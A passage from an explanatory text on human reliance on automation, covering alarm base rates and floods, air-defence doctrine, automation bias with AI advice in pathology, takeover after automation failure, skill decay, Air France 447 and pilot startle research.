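The alarm is far from useless. It raises the probability of a fault by a factor of 47, and when it does not sound, the chance of a fault is only about one in 98,000. The sensor behind it is also good. In the terms of signal detection theory from the previous section, its sensitivity (d′) is about 4.4, well above the 2.5 of the operator in the earlier example. Engineers can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but they then miss more faults:

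| Faults that trigger the alarm | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 75% | 0.01% | 88% |

A designer who fears blame for a missed fault will tend to choose the top row, which gives the operator 20 false alarms for each true one.

In the doctoral dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often complied with alarms without checking when a larger share of alarms was true. They also accepted the absence of an alarm more readily when it was a better sign that all was well. When the automation performed worse, they checked its output against other information more often. In Schuler's own experiments, participants used an automated aid to detect threats in images while doing a tracking task. They gave up some detection accuracy to spend more attention on tracking.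 Telling them how likely the automation was to be right helped them adjust slightly faster, though they also learned this from feedback after each trial.

Some of this disuse is therefore sensible. With the 4.7 per cent alarm, responding every time is worthwhile only if the loss from a missed fault is more than about 21 times the loss from a response. That will usually be true if the response is to look at another gauge, but it may not be if the response is to shut down the plant. If a second, independent sensor has the same accuracy and also indicates a fault, the probability of a real fault rises from 4.7 to about 71 per cent. The second sensor would add much less if both shared a faulty power supply. After a long run of false alarms, operators learn to silence the alarm without checking, which is dangerous.

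### Alarm floods

Bayes' rule explains why people distrust a single unreliable alarm, but in an alarm flood, even true alarms may be of little help. In a tightly coupled plant, one failed pump can change the flow, pressure, temperature and level in several vessels, and each change may trigger its own alarm. The operator needs to know about the pump, but its alarm is one line in a long list of alarms about the consequences, and more arrive while they are still reading. Reading the hundred or so alarms at Three Mile Island at five seconds each would have taken more than eight minutes.

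Two closely related standards for the process industries, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, address this problem mostly before an alarm sounds. Under both, an alarm should indicate an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that needs no response should appear elsewhere, such as in a log. For each proposed alarm, the plant has to work out the cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available, then give it a priority. This process, called rationalisation, removes duplicates and alarms that no one can act on.

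The standards also require plants to measure how their alarms perform and to control any alarm suppression. A common benchmark for an alarm flood is more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Engineers can reduce floods by grouping alarms that share a cause, or by automatically suppressing alarms that are expected in a particular state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump the operator has deliberately stopped.

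Suppressing alarms can itself cause omission errors. If the software wrongly registers the pump as stopped by the operator, it hides an alarm that the operator has learned to depend on. A shorter alarm list is easier to use, but it gives the operator more reason to assume that anything missing from it is fine.

### Patriot and Aegis

How operators rely on automation also depends on their organisation's rules. The standard comparison is between two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot, which launches missiles from the ground, and the Navy's Aegis, which defends ships. Both track objects in the air, help classify them, and can help crews engage incoming missiles that leave little time for discussion.

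In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes Patriot's friendly-fire engagements to errors in classifying tracks, the radar's records of moving objects. It also reports that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in fully automatic mode while operators monitored it.

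When an organisation chooses a system's mode, it in effect decides in advance what happens if an operator hesitates. In a semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and waits for approval, so a doubtful operator who does nothing prevents the launch. In an automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator intervenes, so an operator who needs another 20 seconds to check a track may finish too late to stop it.

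Base rates make that decision harder. Suppose that 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles pass through the area, and the system classifies every missile correctly but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Half of the objects it identifies as missiles will be friendly aircraft. Operators trained mainly against simulated missile attacks would expect a much higher proportion to be missiles.

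In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, 2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They trace the difference to training, doctrine, operating procedures and certification, and conclude that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. Hawley and colleagues also argue that soldiers who supervise automated air defence need different selection and training from traditional operators.

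The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of doctrine, because a ship's crew and an Army battery work in different surroundings, face different mixes of threats and have different information about friendly aircraft. The Navy's approach also has risks, and Kahn and colleagues use Aegis as an example of harm from a bias against automation. In the best-known Aegis disaster, in July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A rule that favours human judgement helps only when the people are better informed than the machine or interpret the same information more accurately.

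Private drivers have almost no organisational support of this kind. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He relied too much on the automated steering (misuse) and too little on the warnings (disuse), so the two can occur together. After a federal investigation, Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received an optional written summary of the changes but no training or test.

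### Advice from AI

Many recent experiments on automation bias involve AI systems that give specialists a second opinion. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a judgement that helps laboratories decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. They first worked alone, and two weeks later they assessed the same images with an estimate from an AI system. In both rounds, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

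The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With its help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Because everyone worked alone first, some of this improvement could have come from practice.

To measure automation bias, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one form of DNA sequencing. Among 560 estimates made with the AI, they found 38 in which an expert who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side, agreeing with it. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong moved to the correct side, again agreeing with the AI. Judged by this threshold alone, the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the average error.

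The 38 harmful reversals make up about 7 per cent of all the aided estimates. Most estimates gave no opportunity for such a reversal, because the expert had to be right at first and the AI wrong, so the rate among the cases that did must have been higher. On the other hand, pathologists disagree a good deal when they estimate tumour cells, and some of the 28 might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without any advice. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how often this happens. The 7 per cent rate falls within the range of 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

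Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the advice pulled each estimate, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. An expert who first estimated 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would have a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.51 on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice from others. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality often improves on both. But the experts also moved towards poor advice from the AI, though by less.

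Evidence on time pressure is mixed. Harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, with and without the countdown, though 19 cases may be too few to detect a moderate difference in frequency. The reversals led to larger errors under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, and the average weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In earlier experiments outside pathology, Rice and colleagues found that people depended on automation more when time was short, while Rieger and Manzey found that they depended on it less. These results may differ because reading and using advice also takes time. A pathologist can copy a number in a second, but an operator who has to open another screen to get advice may do better to act on what they already see.

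The findings on expertise are more consistent. More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight, and an earlier study by Dreiseitl and Binder found that less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid contradicted them. Only two of the 28 pathology experts had less than five years' experience, so the new study provides little evidence about beginners. Experience reduced reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it, which fits the earlier finding that professional pilots also make automation errors. Experts who were confident when working alone relied on the AI somewhat less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. Asking them how sure they were of their final answer would therefore have given a supervisor little indication of whether they had checked the AI's.

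The countdown was also a weak imitation of the pressure in a control room. The image stayed the same during the countdown, and the participant then moved on to the next one. A reactor or an aircraft keeps changing while the operator decides, so the advice may be out of date by the time the operator has checked it. A closer test would give trained operators wrong advice during a simulated fault and measure what they did and how much time they had left after checking it.

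Such a test could also show whether explanations help people reject bad advice, which the pathology experiment left open. Everyone in that experiment who received the AI's estimate also saw the cells it had detected and examples of its reasoning, so there was no comparison group without explanations. A pathologist who sees that the software has marked inflammatory cells as tumour cells has a good reason to discount its number. But the same display might make a wrong number look well founded to someone with only ten seconds to look, particularly if most of the cells are marked correctly.

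## Taking control after automation fails

When automation fails, the operator has to notice the failure, understand it, choose a response and carry it out in the time available. How long this takes depends partly on how much of the work the automation had been doing.

### Required and available time

The required time is the total for all four steps, and a takeover fails when it exceeds the available time. Required time varies between people and occasions, usually with a long tail, since a confused operator can take many times longer than a typical one. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, has this shape. If the median required time is m and the standard deviation of its logarithm is σ, then

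P(failure) = 1 − Φ[ln(t(available)/m)/σ]

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a value.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 seconds are available and σ is 0.5. If the median required time is 20 seconds, the operator runs out of time in about 8 per cent of failures. If it is 30 seconds, the operator runs out of time in about 28 per cent. The typical operator finishes in time in both cases, but raising the median by ten seconds more than triples the risk. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent, the median would have to fall to 12.5 seconds.

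The spread matters as well. If the median stays at 20 seconds but σ rises to 0.8, failures rise from 8 to 19 per cent. A training department that records only its crews' median response time would miss this change. (Nuclear risk analysts use similar time distributions, which a later section covers.)

### Out of the loop

An operator who has been relying on automation can be "out of the loop", lacking the awareness or skill to take over quickly. In a lecture for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) divides the problem into failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what it is, and losing the manual skill that the automation replaced. The first two are losses of situation awareness, which is knowing the system's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next.

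Endsley and Kiris (1995) linked situation awareness to recovery time in a navigation experiment. Participants made decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with more automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. Intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved in the decision, better preserved their awareness and speed.

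Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. People remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. A navigator who only approves turns chosen by a computer may therefore learn less about the route and the reasons for it than one who chooses the turns. If this explanation is right, telling operators to watch more carefully would help only partly, because they could look at every display and still retain little.

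### The degree of automation

Designers can choose the degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The usual stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, much the same steps as in a takeover. In Wickens's example of a collision-avoidance aid, a simple version displays all nearby aircraft, and a more automated one displays only the greatest threat. A later-stage version suggests climbing or turning left, and the most automated version orders the pilot to climb. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* applies the same ordering to alarms, ranking one that identifies the critical situation above a general master alarm but below a system that also advises the operator how to respond.

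In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures the correlation between the two rankings. Tau ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no overall relation) to +1 (complete agreement).

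| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen it when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence for the benefit is stronger than for the harm. Nine experiments measured performance after a failure. Higher degrees of automation were associated with worse performance in five, had essentially no relation to it in three, and were associated with modestly better performance in one. Wickens describes automation's effect on situation awareness as weak, and cautions that the correlation between the two does not prove that reduced situation awareness causes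 the poorer recovery.

Tau measures only how consistently the rankings line up, so an average of −0.34 does not tell a plant designer whether operators took one extra second to recover or thirty. Onnasch and colleagues assigned different ranks only when an experiment had found a statistically significant difference, so real effects in small experiments could have been recorded as ties. Most of the participants were students.

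The clearest finding for designers comes from six experiments that compared automation on either side of the step from analysing information to choosing actions. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after failure. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery matters. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after failure, and both came from members of the same research group. The recommendation is plausible and fits the generation effect, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for a design rule.

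More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather develop design principles from observations of complex work. In 2020 they reported finding no such trade-off in complex work settings. Experienced crews with procedures, colleagues and rich displays may be able to recover in ways that a student at a desktop cannot. But a control-room study can include only a few crews and faults, so it could miss a moderate effect.

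Two experiments that Wickens describes show how the trade-off can arise and how a display might reduce it. In the first, participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials in which the automation was correct. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the path into a table, and the proximity warning failed too. Participants with the autopilot had done best on the earlier trials but did worst on this one. The guidance line gave some of the autopilot's benefit, with little of its disadvantage when the automation failed.

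The second experiment tested 48 people with air traffic control experience. A computer advised them how to keep aircraft apart, and it was always right until it recommended a manoeuvre that would create a conflict with another aircraft. Half of the participants had an extra display of the aircraft's heights, which let them see what the advice would do. The display improved routine performance slightly and greatly reduced the damage from the first wrong recommendation. This suggests that designers can sometimes improve recovery without giving up useful automation. However, the advice went wrong in height, which was exactly what the display showed, and a designer who does not know how automation will fail cannot be sure of choosing the right information to display.

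### Manual and cognitive skill

A good display does little to help a pilot who has forgotten how to respond to it. When people stop using their skills, those that depend on thinking tend to fade more than those that depend on well-learned physical routines, according to research summarised in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024). The term "manual flying" is therefore misleading, because flying without automation requires both kinds of skill. The pilot has to hold the aircraft steady, but also know where it is, plan the next steps and recognise a faulty instrument.

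Casner and colleagues (2014) tested these abilities separately. In a simulator, they took the automation away from airline pilots who had learned to fly manually but had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. Macnamara and colleagues report that the pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were rusty but largely intact. The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps, making planned changes to the route, and recognising and handling instrument failures. A check flight in which the pilot hand-flies one approach with working instruments would miss most of these problems.

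Manual control skills can also decline without practice, however. Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. These results do not flatly contradict Casner's, since a pilot can control an aircraft safely while flying less precisely than a colleague who flies by hand every day.

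Some of the newer evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between patients or working conditions could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they may not have known it. Macnamara and colleagues point out that experts who keep getting good results with an aid have little reason to suspect that their unaided performance is getting worse.

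*GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that an American safety committee linked declining hand-flying skill to crashes of private and other non-airline aircraft into the ground. The committee also warned that an autopilot can hold heading or height while ice builds up or fuel becomes unbalanced, an example of the camouflage that Bainbridge described. The warning is based on accident reviews and does not measure how much skill pilots have lost. The number of such crashes does not measure it either, because pilots can fly into terrain for many reasons.

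The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots regularly fly by hand. The difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots gives this advice some support, but the two groups differ in more than their recent practice. A stronger test would measure the same pilots before and after a period of regular hand flying, with a comparison group that kept its usual routine. It would also have to measure navigation and diagnosis, because a pilot who steers by hand while a computer draws the route on a map is practising only part of the job.

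### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Searchers recovered the flight recorders in 2011. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, used them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second in its final report in 2012.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet near storm clouds. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots, one flying and one monitoring. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, tubes that face the airflow and measure airspeed. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched the flight controls to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the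 oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time | Seconds since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | Autopilot disconnects; flying pilot takes control and raises the nose |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | Monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | Left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
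| 2:10:51 | 46 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously; flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 2:11:06 | 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| About 2:11:42 | 97 | Captain returns; stall warning stops within seconds |
| 2:12:02 | 117 | Monitoring pilot says they have no valid indications |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | Recording ends |

The crew immediately noticed the loud disconnection of the autopilot, which was much more conspicuous than the change in speed. The flying pilot acted before either of them understood the cause. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick from side to side, almost to its limits. He also pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The BEA attributed the size of these first inputs partly to startle, the subject of the next section, and partly to a lack of practice in hand flying at high altitude.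 It could not establish why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or acting on a wish to climb that he had expressed before the failure.

The original fault left the crew more time than this sequence suggests. The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. In alternate law the aircraft still tended to hold level flight unless a pilot moved the stick. Thrust was slightly too low to maintain speed indefinitely, but the crew did not need to make a large correction in the first few seconds. The climb quickly reduced the aircraft's speed, and within a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could keep flying. The available time therefore depended partly on the crew, whose inputs turned a temporary loss of information into an emergency with little time to recover.

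The monitoring pilot saw the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these instructions imprecise but sufficient in the short term. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the monitoring pilot went back to looking for the fault.

The cockpit's central display listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but showed no message that the measured speeds disagreed, although the computers had detected this. Both pilots remarked on the loss of speed information, yet neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, though at low altitude and without the stream of messages they now faced.

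Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, though it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Another alert had already been sounding for most of the time since the disconnection, and the earlier, brief stall warnings could have seemed false. The flying pilot may also have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He had been trained to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with an approaching stall, though on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The bars on his main display that show where to point the nose had also disappeared and then come back, now indicating a climb. These explanations are inferences from the pilots' words and actions. The recorders did not capture everything on the display in front of the flying pilot, who sat on the right.

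The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, which silenced the alarm in the middle of the stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurements became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, after which it stopped. The captain, who had missed the beginning, returned to a cockpit where the alarm kept stopping and starting, and he did not identify the stall either. By about 2:12 the angle of attack was around 40 degrees, and the BEA doubted that even a crew with a good understanding of the situation could have recovered.

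The co-pilots had probably never acquired the skills they needed, rather than losing them. They had received no training in hand flying at high altitude. Their few stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they had expected the warning and prepared their response. More hand-flown landings would not have filled that gap. The flight also shows that hand control and diagnosis cannot be fully separated. The flying pilot's handling of the aircraft took up attention he needed to work out what was happening, and made the situation harder for both pilots to understand.

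Other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also failed to apply the emergency manoeuvre, and nearly all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. They stayed close to their flight path and survived. The sustained climb was therefore unusual, even though crews commonly failed to diagnose the fault. This is a strong reason to train pilots to hold a known nose angle and thrust setting before they look for a cause. The other crews' responses also undermined the assumption (examined in a later section) that crews would stabilise the aircraft and then quickly find the right procedure. The BEA recommended regular training in stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack.

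The argument over responsibility continued long after the investigation ended. In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and failing to inform airlines properly, and Air France for inadequate training and information. It accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but held that nobody had sufficiently prepared them for such a complex failure. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

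## How startle, surprise and stress change performance

The BEA attributed the flying pilot's first inputs on Air France 447 partly to startle. Regulators in Europe and the United States have since added startle and surprise to pilots' training in recovering from a loss of control. The two are different responses, although people in aviation often use the words interchangeably. Preparing a pilot for one may do little to prepare them for the other.

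### Startle, surprise, acute stress and fear

Startle is a fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang or a lurch. Muscles in the face react about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, while the front of the brain needs about half a second to process it (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*). Even someone who expects a loud noise can startle at it.

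Surprise is the response to an event that does not match what a person expected. It does not require an intense stimulus, and it can occur when an expected event doesn't happen, as when an autopilot fails to begin a descent. Acute stress arises when people judge that a situation strains or exceeds their ability to cope and threatens their wellbeing. Fear is the emotion people feel when they perceive danger, and it makes a startle stronger.

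| Response | Trigger | Duration | Main effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle | Sudden, intense stimulus | Reflex in a fraction of a second; movements disturbed for up to about 10 seconds | Interrupts the task and draws attention to the stimulus |
| Surprise | Mismatch between expectation and observation | Until the person finds an explanation | Takes up time and thought |
| Acute stress | Demands that seem too great | As long as the demands seem too great | Reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch tasks |
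| Fear | Perceived danger | As long as the danger seems real | Prepares the body to fight or flee |

Thinking can take longer to recover than movement. In laboratory experiments that Diarra and colleagues review, a sudden loud noise impaired mental subtraction for about 30 seconds and symbol matching for 17 to 31 seconds. Thackray concluded that simple movements recover within one to three seconds of a startling or merely surprising event, but that emotional arousal can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. An operator who has 40 seconds to diagnose a fault and act could therefore be impaired for all of that time.

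Martin and colleagues tested the effect of startle in a setting closer to real work. Eighteen pilots flew a simulated approach in weather that would force them to abandon the landing at a set height. On the way down, they heard a fire bell and then a loud bang. A third of them started to climb away later than they did on a second approach without the noises, and some continued an unstable approach. However, the approach with the noises always came first, so practice could explain part of the improvement on the second.

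### From an unexpected event to a wrong interpretation

Startle can explain a few seconds of poor performance, but crews sometimes misunderstand a fault for much longer. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) offers a model of how this happens. It is based on frames. A frame is a person's stored knowledge of how a type of situation usually develops, which information matters and what to do. For example, a pilot's frame for a normal climb directs their eyes to a few instruments and lets them act without much thought.

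Suppose the aircraft suddenly swings to the right. If the movement is violent, the pilot at first automatically appraises it as a threat. The pilot startles, their heart speeds up and their attention goes to its source. If this proves to be a false alarm, the reaction fades and the pilot carries on with the same frame.

The pilot is also surprised if the mismatch between the swing and the frame passes a threshold, so a faint or unlikely sign may go unnoticed. To make sense of the mismatch, the pilot may decide that they misperceived something and keep the frame, or add a detail to it (the climb is normal but gusty). If neither works, they have to replace the frame with another, such as "engine failure". Landman and colleagues call this reframing. People tend to avoid it, perhaps because it takes effort.

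Stress makes reframing harder. It occupies working memory and draws attention to whatever is loudest or most threatening, when the pilot needs to search deliberately for information that would distinguish between explanations. Stressed people also prefer familiar and simple solutions. A pilot with the wrong frame may therefore act on it promptly, while one who has lost a frame without finding another cannot tell which readings matter and deals with them one at a time. Failing to understand the problem can then cause more stress.

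The model combines earlier theories but does not quantify the links between its parts, so it cannot predict how long reframing will take. It does predict that the same event will cause more trouble when it is unexpected. In the doctoral thesis *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019), twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall just before facing stalls in a simulator, once with warning and once without. They followed the recovery procedure significantly less well without warning.

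The procedure in that experiment required pilots to reduce the wing's angle to the airflow before levelling the wings, but all twenty levelled the wings first, even when they expected the stall. Landman took this as a sign that intuitive responses are hard to suppress under startle and surprise. Habit seems a simpler explanation, since the pilots made the same mistake whether or not they were warned.

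The model also predicts that a wrong frame can mislead people who are not under great stress. In two further experiments, one in a simulator and one in a real aircraft, Landman and colleagues misled non-pilots about which way the aircraft was tilting and then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon. The false expectation made them more likely to roll the wrong way. They made this error too quickly for it to have come from being overwhelmed, and some took a considerable time to correct it. Calming people would therefore not prevent every error of this kind.

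### Engine failures with and without warning

Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, tested 22 private and commercial pilots in a fixed simulator. They dealt with an engine failure once when they expected it and once when they did not, and she reported a striking difference between the two. The pilots had between 15 and 2,050 hours of flying experience, according to PsyPost's *Eye tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt*. Kinney later published the work with her supervisor, the psychologist David O'Hare.

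No pilot crashed after the expected failure. After the unexpected one, 12 of the 22 (54.5 per cent) landed safely, and the other ten crashed or tried to land on water. If the two flights were equally difficult and the warning made no difference, the chance of all ten crashes following the same kind of failure would be about one in 500. But with only 22 pilots in the study, the true crash rate for similar pilots after an unexpected failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 68 per cent.

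The crashes do not seem to have come from slow first reactions. Pilots should close the throttle after an engine failure, in case a surge of power disturbs the glide. Those who did so took an average of 3.4 seconds without warning and 2.7 seconds with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In each flight, six of the 19 pilots with usable data did not close it at all. Later decisions, such as where to land, may have mattered more. A pilot who knows the engine will fail can choose a landing place beforehand, so planning may partly explain the safe landings after the expected failure, along with the absence of startle.

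Kinney also recorded where the pilots looked. They spent 3.7 per cent of the time looking at the flight displays when the engine failed without warning, compared with 6.5 per cent when they expected the failure. Kinney suggested that this could be attentional narrowing, in which a stressed person focuses on the apparent threat and neglects other information. But pilots learn to look mainly outside after an engine failure, and those who crashed looked at the displays about as much as those who landed safely (3.9 and 3.6 per cent). The experiment provides fair evidence that an unexpected failure changes where pilots look, but not that this change caused the crashes.

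In a second event, a stall, the pilots' gaze changed in the opposite way. When the stall was unexpected, they spent almost four times as much of their time looking at the displays, including instruments that had little to do with the stall. Kinney interpreted this as a search for an explanation. That would fit the surprise part of the model, but a theory that allows for both less and more looking needs a way to predict which will happen. Only 13 pilots experienced the unexpected stall as planned. Five of them failed to lower the nose, and four wrongly reduced power.

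### Measuring startle and surprise separately

An unexpected engine failure can be both startling and surprising, so Kinney's experiment could not show how much each response contributed. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two responses in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft through eight short scenarios. Two were normal flights, and the other six involved an engine failure, flaps that extended on only one side, shifting cargo, a lightning strike, a blank main display or a false stall warning.

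While flying, the pilots heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers measured how much slower each pilot was than in a baseline test on the runway. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on questionnaires scored from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues expected both startle and surprise to impair performance on the digit task.

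The results supported only part of this. Each extra point of startle was associated with a delay of 49 milliseconds, after controlling for surprise, the scenario and differences between pilots. Surprise did not significantly affect speed, and neither startle nor surprise significantly affected accuracy.

Startle has a small effect compared with having to fly a damaged aircraft. A pilot with the highest startle score would respond about 0.2 seconds slower than one with the lowest. The engine failure itself added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, whatever the startle score, and reduced accuracy by about 25 percentage points. In the three scenarios that needed manual corrections, responses remained slower throughout the 28 seconds of measurement. The effects of the lightning and the blank display, which needed no corrections, soon passed.

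The questionnaires make the finding on startle harder to interpret. Two of the six startle statements were that the event shocked the pilot and that it immediately caused stress or frustration, so the score probably measures some stress as well as startle. The pilots also filled in the questionnaires after flying, and those who had struggled might have remembered the event as more startling.

The lack of an effect for surprise is weaker evidence than it may seem. The analysis controlled for differences between scenarios, so it tested whether pilots who were more surprised than others by the same event also responded more slowly, not whether more surprising events slow everyone. Pilots did tend to respond more slowly in the more surprising scenarios (a correlation of 0.72 across the eight scenarios), but those scenarios also tended to be more startling, and eight are too few to separate the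 two effects. The events may also have been too easy to understand. A blank screen is unexpected, but the pilot knows at once that the screen has failed, and so needs no new frame to understand it.

The two experiments had conflicting results on experience. Chen and colleagues found that pilots with more flying hours slowed down less (a correlation of about −0.6), though they were also older. Kinney compared students, private pilots and commercial pilots and found no significant differences in arousal, attention or performance.

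### Does moderate arousal help?

A popular explanation of such results is that performance is best at moderate arousal and worse when a person is half asleep or highly agitated. People usually cite a 1908 experiment in which the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for choosing the wrong one of two boxes. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but medium shocks worked best when the boxes were hard to tell apart. *Level of Arousal*, an aviation reference article, presents this relationship as a simplification that can help explain how stress affects performance.

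The curve is hard to test. In its simplest form,

performance = P(max) − b(A − A*)²

where A is arousal, A* is the best level of arousal and b determines how steeply performance falls on either side. If researchers do not know A* beforehand, almost any result will fit. When a startled pilot does badly, arousal was above A*, and when one does well, it was near A*. A proper test would have to put the same people through at least three levels of arousal while keeping the task the same, and fix the predicted peak before seeing the results.

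Neither simulator experiment did this. In Kinney's, pilots who landed safely after the unexpected engine failure had a slightly higher average heart rate than those who crashed (101 beats per minute against 96). The difference was not significant, and was only about a third of the usual spread between pilots. This doesn't support the idea that high arousal caused the crashes. But it doesn't refute the curve either, because if some pilots crashed from too little arousal and others from too much, their average could match that of the pilots who landed. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to startle, which could not have revealed a peak. They also mention a laboratory study in which startle slightly improved performance on a demanding task.

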